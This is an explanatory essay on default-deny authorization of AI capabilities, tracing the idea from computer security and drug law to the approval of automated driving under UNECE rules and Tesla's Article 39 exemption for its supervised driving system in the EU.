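# Default-deny authorization of AI capabilities and how fixed categories shape design

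## What it means to prohibit a capability unless it is listed

Default-deny authorization forbids people, products or computer programs from doing anything that nobody has expressly permitted. Its opposite, default-permit, allows whatever nobody has expressly forbidden. Both rules are old in law. The English judge John Laws said that a private citizen may do anything the law does not forbid, while a public body may do only what the law allows. Computer security also uses both rules. Under *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, a control in the catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organizations refuse all network traffic at a system's boundary except connections that are essential and approved.

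Artificial intelligence has mostly developed under default-permit. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) observed that policymakers tend to presume a firm's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They proposed reversing this presumption to "unlawfulness by default" for some AI systems, and developed the argument further in a journal article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). Some AI capabilities (anything an AI system can do or be used for) are already subject to default-deny, often because they are part of a product that needed permission long before it contained any AI. Examples include cars that steer themselves and software that reads medical scans.

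### The two rules

With x standing for any capability, the rules are these:

- Default-deny: x may go ahead only if some approved category contains x and x meets that category's requirements.
- Default-permit: x may go ahead unless some prohibition contains x.

An approved category is a defined kind of product, use or action for which permission exists or is available.

Default-deny is usually the stricter rule, but how strict it is depends on what people put in the lists. A default-deny rule with one huge approved category and no requirements attached would forbid almost nothing. Suppose a committee reviews every capability it knows of, accepting some and rejecting the others. Whether it records these decisions as approvals or as prohibitions matters only for the capabilities it did not consider, which a list of approvals forbids and a list of prohibitions allows.

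Suppose a company gives office work to an AI agent, a program that uses software tools on someone's behalf. The managers have decided that it may read calendars and draft emails but may not delete files or make payments. They could record these same decisions as a list of approvals or a list of prohibitions. Then the supplier ships an update that lets the agent telephone people in a synthetic copy of an employee's voice. If the managers listed approvals, the agent cannot make a call until one of them adds calling to the list. If they listed prohibitions, it can call customers that same afternoon and continue until somebody notices and objects.

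The same gap appears in legislation. The European Union's AI Act places heavy duties on AI systems in listed areas of use, including eight in its main list. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that a system in a new domain outside those eight could escape the Act for a long time even if it were obviously dangerous, though other EU laws, such as those on data protection, might still apply.

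### Where the idea comes from

The standard reference in computing is Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." It sets out eight design principles, one of which, "fail-safe defaults," is default-deny: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and gave two reasons for it. First, the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. Second, mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing someone, who soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to fail by letting someone in, which may never be noticed in normal use.

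The argument from complaints is strong when a computer user is locked out but weaker for products, since a patient can hardly complain about a drug that never reached the pharmacy. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight principles as warnings and said they were not absolute rules. Another of the eight, least privilege, holds that a program or person should have only the permissions the task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Default-deny and least privilege are usually used together, but a default-deny list can approve far more than any task requires. Later guidance still favors default-deny without requiring it everywhere. In its rules on which programs may run on a computer, NIST accepts either a list of banned software or a list of permitted software, and calls the permitted list, now often known as an allowlist, the stronger policy.

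Default-deny entered product law because of a disaster. In the summer of 1937, Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide. The company's laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates across the United States. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing approval rules for advanced AI.

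Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before marketing it. The Act was not fully default-deny because, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Amendments in 1962 required companies to wait for the FDA to approve the application, with a decision due within 180 days or however long the review required.

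Congress finally acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects, almost all of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin. Refusing to approve the drug for sale did not by itself keep it from patients. According to the FDA history, the American licensee distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge, and the agency later traced 17 American cases of birth defects to it.

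Similar requirements followed for other products. The FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, describes laws of 1954, 1958 and 1960 that made manufacturers responsible for establishing the safety of pesticide residues, food additives and color additives. Medical devices stayed largely outside any such review until 1976.

### The parts of a regime

Drug law and an agent's tool permissions share seven parts: a default, a list, a matching test, a standard of proof, an exception route, a change rule, and a procedure for amending the list.

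The default determines what happens to anything that is on no list and, as the 60-day clock shows, to an application that nobody has answered. The list contains the approved categories and the requirements for each. The matching test determines whether a capability falls in a category, and the outcome depends greatly on whether the maker, an official, or a few lines of code applies the test. In the office example, someone could argue that a telephone call is only a drafted email read aloud. Under a loose matching test, that argument would succeed and the default would never apply.

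Cabral would rather replace closed lists for AI with providers' assessments of the risk of their own systems, keeping the existing entries as a presumption that a provider can rebut. The obvious objection is that providers have the most to gain from a lenient assessment. Cabral replies that the presumption would maintain the current level of protection and that enforcement would deal with much of the rest. This reply works for uses already on the list, but protection against new uses, which are the reason for the proposal, would depend entirely on enforcement.

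The proof required can matter as much as the default. Between 1938 and 1962, a new drug generally needed evidence of safety, but the FDA only sometimes required evidence that it worked, for instance where a proven treatment for a deadly condition already existed. After 1962, the agency had panels from the National Academy of Sciences review about 3,400 of the formulations it had let through. The FDA reports that about one in three of the new drugs approved in those years were eventually found ineffective, although all of them had passed a premarket review that tested mostly for safety.

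An exception route is a lawful way to get permission for something that fits no approved category. Under American device law, for example, a maker whose device is not close enough to anything already on the market can file a full application for approval. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a study of US device review, notes that the maker can instead ask for evaluation under the de novo pathway. Without such a route, a new thing has to wait until somebody changes the list.

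The change rule determines which later modifications need new permission, and it matters much more for software than for canned tomatoes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and then asks it to summarize the same issue. The new task needs different permissions. Wiping the agent's memory and working out the permissions again is secure but discards useful context. Adjusting the existing permissions without wiping the memory means making a security decision while the memory contains text written by strangers.

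The last element is the procedure for amending the list, which adds or removes a whole kind of capability or use, whereas an exception admits a single case. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can add a use to the main list of high-risk systems by a relatively quick legal instrument if the use falls within one of eight areas and carries at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as the overall level of protection does not drop. Adding a use outside the eight areas requires legislation, which is slow. Cabral cites a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval.

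### How categories get their edges

A category needs a boundary, and rule-writers have drawn boundaries in at least five ways.

Categories can be defined by function, meaning what a system does. The AI Act's list includes systems for recognizing emotions, whoever sells them. Categories can also be defined by intended use, meaning the purpose the maker states. Software that filters job applications is on the same list, but the European Commission gives spam filters as an example of AI for which the Act sets no rules, though both may use much the same technique for sorting text.

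Rules can also classify products by how they are made. As the number of possible food ingredients grew, the FDA wrote "recipe standards", which listed the ingredients a product could lawfully contain. A food that departed from its recipe had to be labeled "imitation". By the 1960s, standards covered about half of the American food supply. The scheme in *Certified Safe* also classifies AI models by how they are made, and would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computation.

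In the most familiar American route for medical devices, the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. A category can also be as small as a single action. To have an agent comment on GitLab issue 745, Christodorescu and colleagues would let it open the issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session.

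How a category is defined affects what a designer can change without approval. If it is defined by intended use, engineers may be free to redesign much of the product's interior, but the company cannot advertise it for a new purpose. A recipe standard fixes the ingredients and does not cover advertising.

### Three strengths of control

People use words like "licensing" and "approval" for arrangements that differ a good deal in strength.

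Some rules forbid everything except the kinds of things they list. Anything that fits a listed kind can go ahead without a further application. An allowlist of network connections works this way.

Other things are forbidden until individually approved, so being in a listed category gives only the right to apply. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Its main model is the certification of new aircraft types. A manufacturer brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, the two agree on ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer may produce and sell the aircraft once the agency has verified the results.

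Still other things are permitted by default but must meet requirements if their use is on a list of risky uses. This default-permit approach reverses the maker's incentive. A firm that needs a listing to sell its product will try to get into a category, but it will try to stay out if a listing brings only paperwork and cost.

Many working regimes mix these strengths. Roughly, they fall as follows:

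| Regime | Strength of control |
|---|---|
| Vehicle type approval | Forbidden until individually approved, against rules written for particular functions |
| European exemption for new vehicle technology | Forbidden until individually approved, for technology the existing rules do not cover |
| Medical devices in the US | Forbidden until individually reviewed, apart from exempt kinds that include most of the lowest-risk class |
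| Generative AI in medicine | The same as for devices if the software meets the legal definition of a device, and otherwise free of device review |
| EU AI Act | Mostly free unless a listed use triggers requirements, with a few outright prohibitions |
| General-purpose models | In the EU, free to release subject to duties; some proposals would forbid the largest until individually approved |
| AI agents | Forbidden unless listed, action by action, where the operator uses an allowlist |

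The AI Act's place in the table may surprise readers who know it as the strictest AI law in a major economy. It prohibits some practices and sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before anyone sells or uses them. But the European Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU as minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no requirements for those. The Act is also not yet fully in force. After amendments in 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, gives 2028 as the year in which the law takes full effect.

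## Vehicle type approval: permitting automated driving one function at a time

A carmaker in Europe cannot sell a new model until a public authority has approved the design, a process called type approval. The authority examines a representative vehicle, and its certificate covers every car the maker builds to the same design. EU law requires approval for systems and components as well as complete vehicles, so a car's certificate depends on many separate approvals for its brakes, lamps, steering and other parts. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their parts.

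Much of the technical detail comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also makes rules for countries outside Europe, such as Japan. Under a 1958 treaty, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes numbered regulations, each covering one aspect of a vehicle. These regulations supply the approved categories in a default-deny system. A computer could steer only if a regulation allowed it, and for years the regulations allowed very little automated steering.

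### From application to certificate

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed, is a typical example. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a country that belongs to the treaty, submitting a description of the vehicle type, documents explaining the system's basic design and how it connects to the rest of the vehicle, and a vehicle to test. The authority, or a testing organization it has designated, audits the documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. If the vehicle meets the listed requirements, the authority must grant approval, even if it objects to the system in principle.

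The wording of each requirement determines how much the maker must prove. "The system shall" means that the car must always comply, including in every test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which even a good system may not comply. "Shall be designed to" applies to requirements that are hard to check by driving the car, so the authority examines the documented design instead, for example by analyzing the system's control strategies.

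*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the authority must also confirm, before granting any approval, that the factory has arrangements to keep production in line with the approved type. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation then accept the approval without repeating the work, and a whole-vehicle approval under EU law is valid in every member state. A maker therefore needs approval from only one authority.

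A software update can require further approval. Under Regulation 171, cars belong to the same type only if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the design of the assistance system. The maker also gives the relevant software an identification number so that authorities can tell which version they approved. Regulation 156 requires makers to check how each update affects the approved characteristics. If an update changes them, the maker needs an extension of the approval or a new one before sending it to customers' cars, but an update that only fixes the music player needs neither.

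This change rule is awkward for a driving system that consists largely of a neural network, because retraining the network can alter its behavior in many situations at once. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogs international vehicle rulemaking, summarizes a Dutch proposal of October 2026 to regulate how the company manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control. Under that proposal, the authority would have to rely on the company's procedures to catch a bad version of a model, rather than re-approving each new version itself.

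### Steering, lane keeping and driver assistance

UNECE and the EU opened automated driving through a series of separate instruments. As of December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Instrument | What it lets a car do | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Help with steering while the driver stays in charge | In lane keeping, sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s² for cars | In force, with many amendments |
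| UN Regulation 157 | Drive itself in a motorway lane while the driver looks away | 60 km/h at first, now 130 km/h | In force since January 2021, higher limit since January 2023 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Drive without a driver in specific uses | 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year | In force, with the limit being lifted first for valet parking |
| UN Regulation 171 | Steer and control speed under the driver's supervision | The driver must stay engaged | In force since September 22, 2024 |
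| UN Regulation 185 | Do all the driving within declared conditions | No general numerical performance limits | Adopted June 24, 2026, not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same | The same | Established June 2026, binding only where a country adopts it |

Older versions of Regulation 79 let a car steer itself only at parking speeds, up to 10 km/h, and allowed brief corrections above that. Amendments in 2017 and 2018 added lettered categories, each with its own limits and tests. Category A covers parking, B1 covers keeping the car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel, and C covers a lane change that the driver commands. The amendments also defined a category B2, for lane keeping over long periods without further confirmation from the driver, but left its requirements blank, so carmakers had no way to get such a system approved.

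One limit is on sideways acceleration, which passengers feel as a push toward the outside of a bend. It equals the square of the car's speed divided by the radius of the bend. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car reaches the maximum on a bend with a radius of about 257 meters at 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second), or about 435 meters at 130 km/h. On a tighter bend, the car has to slow down or leave the steering to the driver, even if the software could have steered through it. For Category C, the 2018 text also required the car to start crossing the lane marking between three and five seconds after the driver asked for the lane change. If another vehicle was still in the way after five seconds, the driver had to start again.

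Tesla changed its European cars to fit these rules. In May 2019 the news site Electrek reported a Europe-only software update that restricted how far the Autosteer feature could turn the wheel and required automatic lane changes to begin within five seconds of the driver's signal. Tesla attributed the update to the revised Regulation 79. This is a clear case of a category changing a product, although it involved one company's software and did not change the car's cameras or motors. The American and European software still differ, and RDW warns that the versions are not directly comparable.

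Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, went further and let the driver stop watching the road. Its first version applied only below 60 km/h, on roads that barred pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and it did not cover lane changes. In practice, this limited its use to motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for a system limited to 60 km/h in December 2021. About two years after UNECE raised the cap to 130 km/h, Mercedes raised its own maximum, but only to 95 km/h. The first cap probably held the product back, but Mercedes's slower response to the higher cap suggests that the rule was by then no longer the main constraint.

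Meanwhile, makers wanted to sell assistance that Regulation 79 did not allow. Slides published by ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, list what new rules for assisted driving were meant to permit: more control by the system, maneuvers that the system starts itself, and driving with hands off the wheel. Regulation 171 followed in 2024. Its introduction describes an "existing regulatory gap" and states the aim of approving systems that go beyond the limits in Regulation 79. It is also less tied to particular uses than Regulation 79, which has specific requirements for each use case. Under Regulation 171, the maker declares an outline of the system and the authority works out what needs checking, using a mix of document audits, physical tests and monitoring of cars in use.

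Road safety groups think the gap was worth keeping, at least in part. Antonio Avenoso, who directs the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), argued in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that Regulation 171 had in effect removed many limits on assisted driving while Europe's arrangements for investigating its safety stayed the same. ETSC also objects to later changes to the regulation. According to its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, a car may now overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways or on the wheel on any road. ETSC mainly worries that people supervise a machine badly once it seems not to need them. In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE likewise warns that drivers may be tempted to supervise a better system less and may even mistake it for a self-driving car. Its remedy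 is a system that monitors the driver and can eventually stop the car, though UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind wanders.

The EU created a separate approval route for fully driverless vehicles in 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 allows them for specific uses under a small-series scheme that exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules and limits each type to 1,500 EU registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to remove that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns when its owner wants it. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. The maker specifies the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and testers place objects of that size around the car, behind curves and on ramps to check whether the car stops.

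Valet parking came first partly because it was ready for large-scale production, but it still had to wait for UNECE to adopt steering and braking requirements for vehicles that can drive either with or without a person. Permitting functions one at a time often causes this difficulty, because a new capability may require changes to several regulations before anyone can approve it.

### The safety case

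The World Forum adopted two regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, which will recognize one another's approvals under it. Global Technical Regulation 26 has matching technical content but comes under a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States and China, each decide whether and how to put it into law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect before about the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified treaty members on July 30 that they had six months to object, and that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them did.

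The new regulation applies to automated driving systems, defined as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, whether or not the system may prompt a person to take over. The maker must describe the conditions in which the system works, called its operational design domain, including geography, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic. Within those conditions, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

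The proof is mainly a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants approval for a delivery van on city streets. It might claim that the van will not hit a child who runs out from between parked cars when a careful driver would have avoided the collision. To argue for this claim, the company would explain how the van slows near parked cars and how quickly it can detect a child and brake. As evidence, it might submit thousands of simulated runs, fewer track tests to show that the simulator is realistic, and records of driving on real streets. The authority can challenge any part of the case and ask for more tests.

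The company must also support the safety case with a safety management system, meaning the organization, procedures and audits it uses to handle risk from development until the vehicle leaves service. It must monitor vehicles after sale and report significant safety events to the authorities. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a March meeting at which Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

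Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a typical requirement: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision." Because the requirement sets no number, it avoids the trouble with the lane-change timer in Regulation 79, and an engineer with a better way to avoid collisions does not need to wait for an amendment. But judgments about what is reasonable may not treat every applicant alike, as a number does. Authorities in different countries could assess the same safety case differently, and a manufacturer may apply to the most lenient one. UNECE's main response is a guidance document and a series of workshops on applying the rules. National experts had discussed nearly 60 changes to the document by July 2026. China's representative told the drafters in January that the corresponding Chinese regulation would add more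 detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that Regulation 185 had no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessments didn't correspond to any requirement.

### What counts as an automated driving system

For a vehicle that clearly drives itself, the 2026 framework removes most of the category problem. A company that teaches its cars to handle roundabouts can extend its safety case and declared conditions without needing a regulation on roundabouts, and the authority examines the changes. In effect, each maker writes a category for its own product and asks the authority to accept it.

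The rules a system must meet therefore depend on how it is defined. A system that can perform the entire driving task comes under Regulation 185, while one that assists a driver comes under Regulation 171. The two may have the same cameras and computers and much the same software. ETSC's *Briefing* notes that they can look nearly identical to the person in the seat, but the driver remains fully responsible when using an assistance system, while an automated system takes responsibility when it is active. The maker has considerable influence over which category its system falls into. If it presents the system as assistance, it does not have to show that the car can drive itself, and the customer remains responsible for the driving. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators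 to keep responsibility clear for the same reason.

Some designs cross the boundary between automated and assisted driving during a single trip. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an automated system hand over to assisted driving when it could not continue, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A different regulation would then apply while the car was moving at highway speed, and the person inside would have to notice the change. The drafters have listed such transitions for a second phase of work.

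Remote help raises a similar question. A British paper of October 2026 distinguishes between a remote worker who gives the car information while it drives itself and one who drives it from a distance. In the second case the system no longer performs the entire driving task, so it is unclear how far rules written for systems that do should apply. The paper proposes that the group agree on categories before definitions.

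Japan has raised the case of end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. The definition plainly includes them, but their safety is difficult to prove. A safety case has to explain why the system behaves safely, and it is hard to trace how such a model reaches a decision or to reconstruct its part in an accident. Japan plans to identify the issues and then consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. If they do, a framework that UNECE meant to be technology-neutral would gain a category based on how engineers build the product.

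This kind of dispute can arise even over ordinary words. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed counting animals as "other road users." Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, noting that the draft already listed animal behavior as something a system must handle. The second-phase group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments.

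### Self-certification and the missing brake pedal

The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterward. None of those standards covers how well a computer drives, so federal law allows a company to sell a self-driving car without prior approval, provided the rest of the car complies.

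In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said the June framework would "break that deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions of widespread automated driving. The American experience suggests that a lack of permission was only part of the deadlock, because companies in the United States needed no federal approval for the driving system and still did not have widespread automated driving for most of that decade.

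Federal law is much stricter about the car's physical design. Regulators wrote the standards assuming a person in the driver's seat, and the brake standard for light vehicles, number 135, requires a foot control. A vehicle without pedals cannot meet it, however well it stops. NHTSA proposed in 2026 to update that standard and number 102 for automated driving, but both changes were still proposals on July 3, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*.

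Until the standards change, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption. Federal law has capped most of these at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. A company can build as many computer-driven cars as it likes if they are otherwise ordinary, but a slow shuttle with no steering wheel needs an exemption and is subject to the cap. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has built its fleet mainly from cars that still have a steering wheel. The rules favor that choice, but so does the cost of designing a vehicle from scratch, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

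UNECE's members addressed the same problem in June 2026 by adopting 92 amendments that adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles, including vehicles with no driver controls. The United States supported the new framework, but Sidley considers it almost certain that NHTSA will not write the UN text into its regulations. American law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case depends on judgment. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with public comments open until July 31, 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace much state regulation.

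For now the states decide whether driverless cars may operate, and California applies default-deny. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Each deployment permit covers only the kinds of roads and conditions in which the company has declared its cars can drive.

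The state used this control on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported that month.

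*Fortune* also reported Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a strong record, but it is an average across a lot of ordinary driving, and the state could not have predicted from it how the cars would respond to a closed freeway. Because the permission was divided by type of road, California could withdraw permission for freeways without taking the whole fleet off the road.

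## The European exemption for new vehicle technology: the Tesla case

Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on approving vehicles, lets a manufacturer seek type approval for a vehicle, system or component whose technology conflicts with existing rules. Tesla used this route for a driver assistance system then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions while a person watches the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave the system provisional approval on April 10, 2026. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, it was legal in 12 of the 27 member states by early December, and the EU had yet to vote on allowing it in all of them.

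### How Article 39 works

Article 39, in the regulation's *Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts*, sets out the procedure in barely a page. The manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority, explaining why the technology is incompatible with the rules and describing its effects on safety and the environment. It must also present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe and clean as the waived rules require. If the application meets these conditions, the authority must grant the approval, subject to authorization by the European Commission.

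While the Commission decides, the authority may grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. It sends the file to the Commission and the other member states. Each of those states' authorities may accept the approval on its own territory by informing the first authority in writing.

Representatives of the member states vote on EU-wide authorization in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission's decision can include restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, and the approval lasts at least 36 months. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months after the decision. Countries that had accepted the provisional approval may still register cars built under it before it ends.

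Article 39 sets no deadline for any of these steps, unlike the American drug law of 1938, which set a 60-day limit. If a vote is postponed, the technology stays legal in the countries that have accepted it and illegal in the rest.

If the Commission authorizes the technology, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the ordinary rules immediately. If the technology conflicts with a UN regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment to that regulation. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the adaptation to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology, including those without an exemption.

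Ford used Article 39 before Tesla did. RDW cites Ford's BlueCruise system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, as an example of an approval by this route. At least part of what Ford needed no longer requires an exemption, because authorities can now approve hands-off assistance on motorways under the ordinary rules, according to Traficom.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved BlueCruise. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements." Europe has no equivalent body to investigate how BlueCruise performs on its roads, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

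### What Tesla needed an exemption for

The Dutch approval falls under UN Regulation 171, the regulation on driver assistance, as Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported. The exemption covers the points on which the system conflicts with that regulation. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of the evidence it gave to regulators, lists five requests. Tesla wanted the system to be able to:

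- start maneuvers such as lane changes itself on highways, without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on all other roads
- start a maneuver even if it has just warned the driver about inattention
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration
- drive faster than the detected speed limit in some cases, to match the surrounding traffic

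The second request goes furthest, because even the loosened version of Regulation 171 that ETSC criticized requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel during such maneuvers outside motorways.

Tesla also argued that the conflict went beyond particular limits. A neural network trained on human driving chooses the car's path, which Tesla considers incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations." This argument is too broad, because a limit on sideways acceleration can apply however a car chooses its path, and by Tesla's own figures FSD reaches 3 m/s² 55–75% less often than people driving Teslas themselves. Traficom justifies some of the exemptions more convincingly, on the narrower ground that the current rules assume separate functions and do not fully apply to a system that works as a single whole. For example, a lane-change function is hard to test if the car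 has no separate function for changing lanes.

### Why it counts as driver assistance

FSD can do most of the driving on a typical trip, yet both Tesla and RDW class it as assistance. Tesla bases this on SAE J3016, an industry standard that sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and responds to hazards. Tesla quotes the standard's explanation that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and does not measure how capable the technology is. Because the classification depends on intended use, better software alone would not move FSD into the automated category as long as Tesla requires a driver to supervise.

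The driver therefore remains legally responsible, and Tesla has to equip the car to monitor the driver. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. If the driver is inattentive, the system gives escalating warnings and eventually brings the car to a controlled stop. After repeated inattention, it locks the driver out for a time. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, describes active monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management."

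Drivers may not be able to take over reliably. Traficom notes that a driver who wants to take over must first move their hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning, and that some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Because the system sometimes reacts faster than a person can, the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel in the United States, a congressman asked federal regulators whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos do not show how common this is, and European cars run different software, but the monitoring is supposed to prevent drivers from sleeping at the wheel.

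Keeping the driver responsible also made it easier for some governments to accept the system. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official was worried about speeding but said the country approved FSD because drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits. Driver responsibility determines who is fined for speeding, but it does not protect pedestrians from a speeding car.

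### The evidence for safety

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, this involved more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD. The main comparison was between test cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

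RDW concluded in June that the system was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems." Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* pointed out that in April RDW had called the system safer than the others. The weaker June claim is closer to the equivalence that Article 39 requires.

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers since approval without any relevant incidents. That is about 600 kilometers per car. Fatal crashes are so rare that ordinary drivers might well have had none over 24 million kilometers, and people who had used the system for a few weeks had had little time to become complacent. RDW had increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month.

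Tesla had far more data, mostly from North America, where drivers covered nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025. Its dashboard compares collision rates with a ratio:

Incidence rate ratio = (collisions per mile with FSD) ÷ (collisions per mile in the comparison group)

The rate of major collisions was 69% lower on arterial roads (a ratio of 0.31) and 40% lower on local access roads (a ratio of 0.60) than for Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

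Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. The company also ran over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with situations such as crosswalks and traffic lights. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77, though Tesla counted no safety-critical events.

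Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or driving difficulty. If people tend to switch FSD off in heavy snow or a confusing construction zone, more of the dangerous miles count as manual driving and FSD looks safer than it is. The collision rates also measure the software and the supervising driver together, so a software mistake that the driver corrects in time does not appear as a collision. This combined measure is reasonable for approving a supervised system, but it reveals little about how the system would perform with a driver who had stopped paying attention.

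Much of the data comes from the United States, where Tesla's software differs from the European version. This weakens both Tesla's American results as evidence for the European system and American crashes as evidence against it.

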